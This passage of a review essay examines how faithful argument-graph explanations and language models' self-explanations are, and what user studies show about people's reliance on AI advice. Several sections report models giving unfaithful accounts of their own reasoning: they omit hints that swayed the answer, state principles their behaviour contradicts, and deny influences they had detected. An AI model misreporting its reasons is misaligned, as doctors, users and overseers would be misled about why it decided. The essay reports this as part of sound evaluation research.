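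Better compression can ease this trade-off. *SpArX* groups neurons by their values in the original network. Kim and Lee compress one layer at a time and recompute the values before moving on, so that compressing each layer can account for errors in the one before it. They tested this on 569 breast-cancer samples. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell by 21%, from 0.0131 to 0.0104 (they give 26%). Structural unfaithfulness, which concerns the inner parts that the explanation displays, fell by only 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

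Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, examined how compressing a neural network affects the explanations. They used the gradient method to score each argument's influence on the output before and after compression, and counted how many of the ten most influential arguments stayed in the top ten.

| Dataset | 10% compression | 50% compression | 90% compression |
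|---|---|---|---|
| iris flowers | 63% | 64% | 75% |
| diabetes | 87% | 71% | 49% |
| breast cancer | 86% | 68% | 47% |
| reoffending (COMPAS) | 93% | 73% | 53% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that compression preserves these scores well, but their test is lenient. To compare the two graphs, they average the original scores within each merged group, so the scores of a neuron that helped the output and one that hurt it can cancel out before the comparison. A small graph also has fewer arguments from which to pick the top ten, which may be why the figure for irises rises.

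The results were worse for the links, with only 25% to 31% of the ten most influential attacks and supports staying in the top ten at just 20% compression, even though these networks had no more than ten neurons in a layer. A compressed graph may therefore show fairly well which parts of the network matter but misrepresent which attacks and supports were most influential. This is a serious fault because the main advantage of an argument explanation over a list of weights is that it shows how the reasons affect one another.

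### How far "faithful by construction" goes

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from weighted argument graphs as "faithful by construction", including those from ArgLLMs, ArgRAG and their own ArgEval. They are right about the step from the graph to the verdict, because the formula uses only the arguments, their links and their scores. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see how each argument affected the verdict.

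Before the formula is applied, the language model has already written the arguments or labelled the passages, usually set the scores, and, in ArgEval, extracted the facts of the case. The graph records the results of this work but not what led to them. The formula could not detect, for instance, that the model had misread the case of the man with a tumour in his thalamus.

Changing the language model shows how much these earlier steps matter. With the same guidelines, treatments and patients, the simplest version of ArgEval (one layer of arguments, neutral starting scores and no template) matched 69% of the labels using gpt-oss-20b and 88% using Qwen3-30B. Each graph faithfully recorded its own calculation, but the graphs can't all have accurately reflected what the guidelines recommend. Each model wrote the arguments, scored them and read the cases, so the comparison doesn't show at which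 step the weaker one went wrong.

ArgLLMs have a further weakness, because the model is given the particular claim before it writes and scores the arguments. If it is already biased towards one answer, it could give higher scores to the arguments for that answer, and the formula would then return it. ArgEval is less exposed to this problem because its model writes and scores the arguments before it is given any patient's details, though it could still be biased towards a treatment in general.

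Each of these steps needs its own test.

| Step | Possible hidden fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| writing the arguments | an argument comes from the model's memory instead of the guideline | delete the relevant passage, rebuild the graph and see whether the argument returns |
| scoring them | the scores follow an answer the model already favours | add "the consultant prefers surgery" to the case and compare the scores |
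| reading the case | the model misreads a fact or leaves it out | reword the description or change an irrelevant detail, then compare the extracted facts |
| any of these | the result is partly chance | repeat the step several times with the same input |

Repetition matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Dejl and colleagues ran both models at a temperature of 1.0, which allows considerable variation. They give one result for each version of ArgEval, so it is unclear how much of the large gap between the versions would remain if they rebuilt every graph. If a treatment scored above 0.5 in six runs out of ten, a doctor shown a single graph from one of those six would see reasons for that score but not that four runs in ten went the other way.

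Dejl and colleagues included each patient's sex in their data, although it normally makes no difference to the choice of treatment for glioblastoma. The invented patients form 180 pairs that differ only in sex. Each patient has a score for each of nine treatments, so 1,620 pairs of scores should be equal. Dejl and colleagues report only how well the scores fit the labels overall. That figure could hide a difference between the sexes, because scores of 0.55 for a woman and 0.95 for a man would both count as "recommended".

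A difference within a pair would be fairly easy to trace. Both patients have the same graphs, so either an argument has a condition that mentions sex, which a doctor could see, or the model extracted different facts from the two descriptions. In an ArgLLM, the patient's sex could also have influenced the arguments' wording and scores, so one would have to examine every argument and its score.

### Asking the model for its reasons

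A user can skip the graph and ask a language model to explain its answer. This leaves no formula to check, so researchers test these self-explanations by changing the question and observing what the model does.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints that pointed to particular answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. They found that the reasoning can leave out factors that affected the answer. Dejl and colleagues cite this result as grounds for using argument graphs instead.

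A hint test can show that an account is incomplete, but it is less suited to showing that an account is good. It considers only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, would get a perfect score. The test also needs models whose answers change in response to hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less and less often with newer models, which leaves researchers with few cases to study.

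### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues, whose study appeared in February 2026, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second case from the same real dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
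3. Five other language models predict how the first model will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 80% with them, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, which means they made a third fewer errors with the explanations.

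The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, correcting between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. The average share corrected was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

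Some explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and about 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one example, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle cannot have been the whole reason.

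Despite this example, the wider pattern gives little support to the idea that models conceal their biases. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, and no more common than usual when they differed in sex, race or age. The models seemed to have more trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

An explanation can be helpful without coming from any special knowledge of how the model works. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family, which had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's reasoning.

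| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. But the outsider's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Perhaps the models judge these cases by much the same criteria, so a good guess about one model's reasons is usually right. Either way, most of the score measures how well an explanation fits the model's behaviour, and a plausible explanation from an outsider can fit nearly as well.

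### Training a model to disclose its influences

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to improve self-explanations directly. They inserted text into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to wanting to take credit, and should not mention it if the answer stays the same.

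During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that influenced its answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The final test measures the correlation between mention and influence across a dataset. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0, which corrects the weakness in the hint test. If half of the insertions change the answer, a correlation of 0.66 could mean that the model mentions 83% of the insertions that mattered and 17% of those that didn't.

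The researchers trained two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose correlations began near zero. After training with single inserted words, Llama reached 0.536 and Qwen 0.404. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they reached 0.664 and 0.607. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for a different experiment, in which the models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether a hint had changed their answer. One of the two pairs may be a copying error.

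In that other experiment, models that had learned to detect an influence still failed to mention it when they explained their answers, and often wrote that the word had made no difference. Detecting what affected an answer and disclosing it appear to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

The training carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on single words scored 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. This matters because nobody can train a model on every influence that could affect it. Cheah and colleagues also measured influence only on the models' answers from before training. Those answers may have changed since, which they acknowledge could account for part of the gain.

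The test checks only whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a form of it, so even a perfect score would not show that explanations describe the word's role correctly. If adding a patient's gastritis to the question changed the answer, an explanation that cited the gastritis as a reason *for* aspirin would still pass. An argument graph has to record the gastritis as either an attack or a support.

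### Whether changing the input is a fair test

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper with no experiments, argues that tests of this kind do not suit self-explanations. It gives three main reasons. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the changed input. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer. And a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the input. For instance, it may still label a review as positive after someone has deleted every word that expressed an opinion.

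They also doubt that a model has any access to the process behind its answers. The model generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, and asking for an explanation can change the answer.

Better experiments can reduce or measure the effect of chance. Cheah and colleagues turned off random sampling when they collected answers. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for gemma-3-27B. The actual scores with explanations were 36% and 35%, so chance accounts for only a minor part of the shortfall.

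The comma is a harder case. If a comma can change the recommendation, the medical reasons were not enough to settle it, and the doctor should know that, even though no one would want an explanation that read "I recommended aspirin because of a comma". A researcher can measure this sensitivity separately by making several trivial edits and checking whether the change under study has a larger effect than those edits do. Herrewijnen and colleagues call for tests that treat this sensitivity as a distinct source of variation.

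Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that, for models that rely on memory, an unchanged answer can be evidence of unfaithfulness. If deleting the words an explanation cites leaves the verdict unchanged, that suggests the words were irrelevant, but they may have been one of several sufficient reasons. Clopidogrel, for example, would have been rejected on price even without the allergy, yet the allergy was a real objection. To rule out this possibility, the researcher also has to remove the other sufficient reasons, which is feasible in an argument graph but difficult in a model whose reasons nobody has listed.

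The main argument for these tests is that they don't require access to the model's internals. If two questions differ in only one respect and the model's answers reliably differ, then that respect caused the difference, whatever process produced the answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues explicitly leave prediction tests aside. Their objection to artificial inputs applies less to Mayne and colleagues, who used real cases.

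Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. GPT-5.2's change in behavior alone shows that its stated principle was incomplete. But an explanation that predicts a model's answers in a thousand similar cases could still describe the wrong process, just as the medical arguments would match every recommendation of a system that looked only at a well-ordered stockroom. There are structural measures for detecting this error in small neural networks, but no equivalent for tests that compare only questions and answers.

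An argument graph can limit where these difficulties arise, though it doesn't remove them. In ArgEval, a comma in a patient's description can affect the result only by changing the list of extracted facts, because the formula always gives the same scores for the same list. A doctor who suspects a mistake can first compare that list with the patient's file, which takes a minute and requires no experiment. Checking the arguments against the guidelines takes much longer, but the hospital can do it before the first patient arrives because ArgEval uses the same graphs for every patient.

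## What people understand and do with argument explanations

A doctor can check ArgEval's list of facts in a minute, but still has to decide to do it. Experiments on how people use explanations measure several different things. If a doctor reads why a program recommends aspirin, an experiment might measure whether the doctor likes the explanation, or understands it well enough to say what part the history of gastritis played or to predict what the program would recommend for the next patient. It might also measure whether the doctor relies on the program appropriately, following its advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

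An explanation can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. In the pharmacy example, doctors might like the medical explanation and find it clear, but it could lead them to predict the system's next recommendation wrongly. Mayne and colleagues measured prediction using language models as the readers. Experiments with people have more often collected ratings or counted how often people follow good and bad advice.

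### Do people judge arguments as the formalisms do?

In Dung's theory, an argument whose only attacker has been defeated is as acceptable as one with no attackers. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 20 people approached in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. In one example, participants read that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. The objection was that the battery is working, because someone changed it that day. The reply was that nobody changed it, because the garage was closed.

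Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six sets of arguments, the average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after an objection and 5.2 after a reply to the objection. The ratings fell and rose as Dung's theory predicts, but the reply restored only 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that seeing one objection prompts people to think of others. Judging from their data, a simpler reason may be that people still partly believed the objections after reading the replies. When 18 other people rated the objections' conclusions, the replies lowered the ratings only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. Anyone who still half believes that the battery is new has some reason to doubt that the car will halt.

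Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment with 103 people and again found that the argument's rating did not fully recover. It was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the reply to the objection. A second group saw all three arguments at once and gave a similar final rating, 5.12. A third group read general versions of the arguments beforehand, and their ratings fell by a similar amount. Both results count against the idea that an unexpected objection unsettles readers.

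Another possibility is that some readers took the attacks to run both ways. Someone who trusts that the battery was changed can use that to object to the claim that it wasn't. On that reading, Dung's theory also leaves the first argument in doubt, so these readers would have reasoned as the theory requires.

In a weighted argument graph, an argument weakened by an attack can recover part of its strength when the attacker is itself attacked. If three arguments each have a base score of 0.8, DF-QuAD gives the first a strength of 0.8 on its own, 0.16 when the second attacks it, and 0.67 when the third attacks the second. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against treating people's ratings as support for such formulas. People also reason poorly about probabilities, and their mistakes are not considered evidence against probability theory.

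However, people's habits matter for explanations whether or not those habits are rational. A doctor who reads that gastritis counts against aspirin, and that an inhibitor addresses this problem, may end up less confident than one who reads only about the benefits. Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of persuasive programs to avoid revealing an objection, even when the program can rebut it. A hospital should want the objection and the reply disclosed, because the doctor needs to know that aspirin's safety depends on the inhibitor.

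In a second experiment, with 47 people, some participants saw two replies that contradicted each other. The original argument was that Cody cannot escape by flying, and the counterargument was that Cody flies because Cody is a bird. One reply to the counterargument said that Cody is a rabbit and the other that Cody is a cat, so either way Cody is not a bird. Participants' confidence in the original argument recovered about as much as it did with a single reply. Every preferred extension contains that argument, but the grounded extension contains none of these arguments because the two replies attack each other. A program that uses the grounded extension may therefore leave out a conclusion that its users find reasonable.

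### Knowledge that the program lacks

The subject of an argument can also affect people's verdicts. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (2014), Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren gave each of 161 people one of eight short texts, which they had written by hand from rules in a formal argumentation system designed for legal reasoning. In four of the texts, two speakers disagree and the reader has a reason to trust the second one more, so the formal verdict favours the second speaker. Each of the other four adds an argument that leaves the formal verdict undecided.

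| Subject | Agreed with the formal verdict for the second speaker | Agreed with the formal verdict of undecided |
|---|---|---|
| weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| politics | 63% | 68% |
| buying a used car | 68% | 52% |
| romance | 69% | 16% |

The formal verdict was the most common answer for seven of the eight texts. The exception was a text about a romantic relationship, where 48% sided with the first speaker. That text also had a different logical form from the others, so its subject may not explain the difference.

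The weather and car texts had the same logical form, which makes them easier to compare. Where the formal verdict favoured the second speaker, 45% of readers were undecided about the weather and 32% about the car. With about 20 readers per text, this difference could be due to chance, but their reasons also differed. Most of those undecided about the weather cited facts about the subject, such as that forecasts are "notoriously inaccurate", while those undecided about the car mainly said they lacked information.

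Doctors will also bring their own knowledge to an explanation. A doctor who knows that the use of inhibitors with clopidogrel is disputed may understand an argument that is sound by the program's rules and still reject it. *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017) calls the evidence on whether formal argumentation matches human reasoning "far from conclusive".

### What doctors thought of three kinds of argument

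Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, showed eight physicians explanations for ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were epilepsy, fainting and psychogenic seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have a psychological cause. The explanations followed three templates, shown here for a diagnosis of epilepsy:

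- **Attribution:** because of these two features, the patient most likely has epilepsy.
- **Counterfactual:** if these two features had been different, the patient would most likely have fainted. A second sentence does the same for psychogenic seizures.
- **Exclusion:** because of these two features, fainting is unlikely. A second sentence does the same for psychogenic seizures.

The program being explained was a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how risk factors, diseases and symptoms are related. The researchers filled the explanation templates using LIME and a counterfactual tool, so the study tests the form of an explanation, not a program that decides by argument. If LIME picked a feature that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one from the list. This made the attribution arguments more plausible but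 less faithful to the network.

The doctors rated the attribution arguments as the clearest and most plausible, but most were reluctant to use any of the three kinds of explanation with a colleague. The form of the explanations was probably not the main obstacle, since the doctors often excluded the alternatives when they explained their own diagnoses, yet gave the exclusion template low ratings.

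In interviews, the doctors said nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same templates for simple and difficult cases. An argument-based program could help with the complaint about templates, because a dispute tree grows with the number of objections. To help with the complaint about reliability and certainty, it would also have to report how often its recommendations were right.

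The study could not show whether the explanations improved diagnosis. The doctors had already made their own diagnoses, and all of them were right in eight of the ten cases. In the other two, all were right except two doctors who gave no answer.

Researchers have also asked professionals about programs that actually reason by argument. In a 2013 study described by Liedeker and colleagues, Grando and colleagues used an implementation of Dung's model to explain patients' unexpected responses to treatment. In some situations, clinicians preferred fewer explanations and preferred text to diagrams. The lawyers and judges who tested Zhong and colleagues' theft-case program also rated generated text slightly above dispute trees. Neither result shows which format leads to better decisions.

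### Who likes to see arguments

Readers may also differ in how much they want from an explanation. In *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler asked 60 students to choose a camera from five recommendations. One group read only that the cameras were highly rated. A second read that the cameras suited their preferences and those of similar users. The third read reasons for and against each camera, arranged using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which evidence and further backing support a claim.

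The third group rated the explanation quality, the amount of information and their overall satisfaction higher than the first group did. Naveed and colleagues conclude that only intuitive thinkers benefited, because the effect of the explanations depended on participants' scores for intuitive thinking but not for rational thinking.

This conclusion rests on little data. The analysis treated each score for intuitive thinking as a separate category, which divided 60 people into 35 groups. The argumentative version also contained more information, such as photographers' reviews, so its advantage may not have come from the arguments. The study did not use a working recommender. Everyone saw the same cameras, and the researchers had written the arguments in advance. The study measured whether people liked text written as arguments and accepted the system, but did not measure whether they chose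 better cameras.

### Following the advice when it is wrong

To measure reliance, researchers include some cases in which the program is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Overall accuracy can stay about the same while both change, because an explanation that persuades people to accept more advice will correct some of their mistakes and introduce others.

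In a study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, 306 people judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, after which they could change their answer. One group received only the advice. The others could also use a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces to explore explanations, such as which features mattered most and what change would reverse the prediction. One chat interface prompted users to compare the AI's reasons with their own, and another used a language model.

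The first two columns of figures cover cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

| Explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| scripted chat with comparison | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
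| language-model chat | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly less likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice, and the language-model chat had the worst result. Only the scripted chat made people significantly more likely to switch when the advice was right. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. He and colleagues also asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and compared the answers with the features that most influenced the AI's. The match was significantly worse for the language-model chat than for the other three. They treat this match as an objective measure of understanding, although someone could understand how the AI weighs the features and still disagree with it.

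He and colleagues write in their summary that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but their test of that hypothesis found no significant improvement. They suspect the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understand something better than they do. The chats answered questions about a prediction made by other means, so they did not test the argument-based dialogues described earlier. The results still show that a program can answer a user's questions and leave the user less able to resist its mistakes.

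Written explanations can have a similar effect without conversation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

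None of the explanation styles changed people's accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction significantly more often, and extremely persuasive ones did not increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, so neutral wording does not protect against over-reliance. The explanations were written as arguments for a prediction and did not show objections and replies the way a dispute tree does, so the experiment did not test whether seeing the objections would make people more careful.

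### Maps of arguments compared with text

An argument map might make bad reasoning easier to catch, because the reader can check each link separately. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 204 people. About half were given verbal puzzles, such as working out from a record of someone's day when they could have gone to the park. The rest were given visual puzzles, in which they had to find the figure that completed a pattern.

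For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read a language model's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer for five of the questions. Some participants read it as text with headings and bullet points, while others saw it as an interactive map of premises and conclusions, with different colours for support and objections. The researchers generated the text from the map, so both versions contained the same reasoning.

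The table shows how results with the map differed from results with the text. All but the last row are in percentage points.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| followed wrong reasoning | −14 | about +11 |
| rejected right reasoning | about +3 | +19 |
| replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +13 | −23 |
| accepted right or rejected wrong reasoning | about +3 | −17 |
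| satisfaction, in rating points | −0.76 | +0.74 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the published interaction effects, and those differences could be due to chance.

On the verbal puzzles, the map helped only with the hard questions, where people followed wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often. Each person saw four hard questions with wrong reasoning, so the map prevented a little less than one such mistake per person. Across all the verbal questions, the improvement in appropriate decisions was too small to be reliable.

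On the visual puzzles, people who saw the maps clearly rejected correct reasoning more often and found fewer right answers, but the increase in following wrong reasoning was uncertain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the maps made flawed reasoning seem more credible. Given these results, the maps seem instead to have made the reasoning harder to use, whether it was right or wrong. People also spent less time on each question with the maps, 28 seconds compared with 37.

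Differences in the kind of mistake may help explain the contrast. In the verbal puzzles, the flawed reasoning most often drew a wrong conclusion from true statements, which a reader can spot by checking a link in the map. In the visual puzzles, it often contained false statements about the picture. A reader can catch these only by looking at the picture, and the map did not show where to look. A map of ArgEval's arguments would have the same limitation if the program had misread a patient's scan.

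In both tasks, people were more satisfied with the format that worked less well for them. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they prefer maps or text could therefore choose the wrong format.

On the verbal puzzles, people who enjoy effortful thinking followed wrong reasoning 20 points less often with the map, but it had no reliable effect on other people. Across both tasks, those who enjoy effortful thinking also rejected more right reasoning with the map, so part of the benefit may have been general scepticism. This is compatible with the camera study, in which intuitive thinkers benefited, because that study measured ratings, and the readers who most like to see arguments may not be the ones who use them to catch mistakes.

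The maps in this experiment showed GPT-5.4's reasons for an answer the researchers had chosen, right or wrong, and did not explain how a program had decided. The experiment tests whether people can recognise a bad argument when they see it as a map. People need this ability to contest a program that decides by argument, but it is not sufficient.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a different solution to over-reliance in 2023. His "evaluative AI" helps people identify the likely options and gives evidence for and against each one, without recommending any. People decide what to examine and when. A program that builds arguments about every option already has the material for this. It would show the doctor the arguments for and against aspirin and clopidogrel, but not its own verdict.

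Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested part of the proposal on 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median. The AI was a simple statistical model, and its evidence was the facts that had raised or lowered its estimate, shown as bar charts and text. It was therefore not an argumentation system either.

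The study scored estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance that an income is above the median scores 0.04 if it is and 0.64 if it is not, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.200 | 41 |
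| recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group, which tested Miller's proposal, scored worst, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. All three groups with access to evidence took significantly longer than the group without help. Only 57 of the 91 participants who could request evidence looked at both sides for all four people.

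Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided. Those without help named an average of 3.1 facts about the people they had judged, those who could request evidence named 1.6, and the other groups with help averaged between 1.7 and 2.0. Miller hoped that his approach would keep people thinking for themselves, but evidence without a recommendation may have replaced their own reasoning as much as a recommendation did.

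Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) with the opposite result. Participants used six features to sort houses into low, medium and high prices. Evidence about the options led to better decisions than recommendations did, without taking more time. One difference is that some of the evidence was visible from the start. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw the evidence immediately scored better than those who had to request it, but the difference was not reliable.

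The chat that He and colleagues designed to prompt users to compare reasons also drew on Miller's proposal. It led to no more trust or appropriate reliance than the ordinary scripted chat. But it still gave users the AI's recommendation, so it tested only the part of the proposal about comparing reasons.

None of these experiments tests Miller's proposal in the setting he intended it for, which is infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, such as a doctor's choice between several possible diagnoses. Kornowicz's participants were members of the public who could win a bonus of up to £6. The AI was also not much better at the task than they were, since 44% of those without help beat it. Even people who used its evidence well therefore had little to gain.
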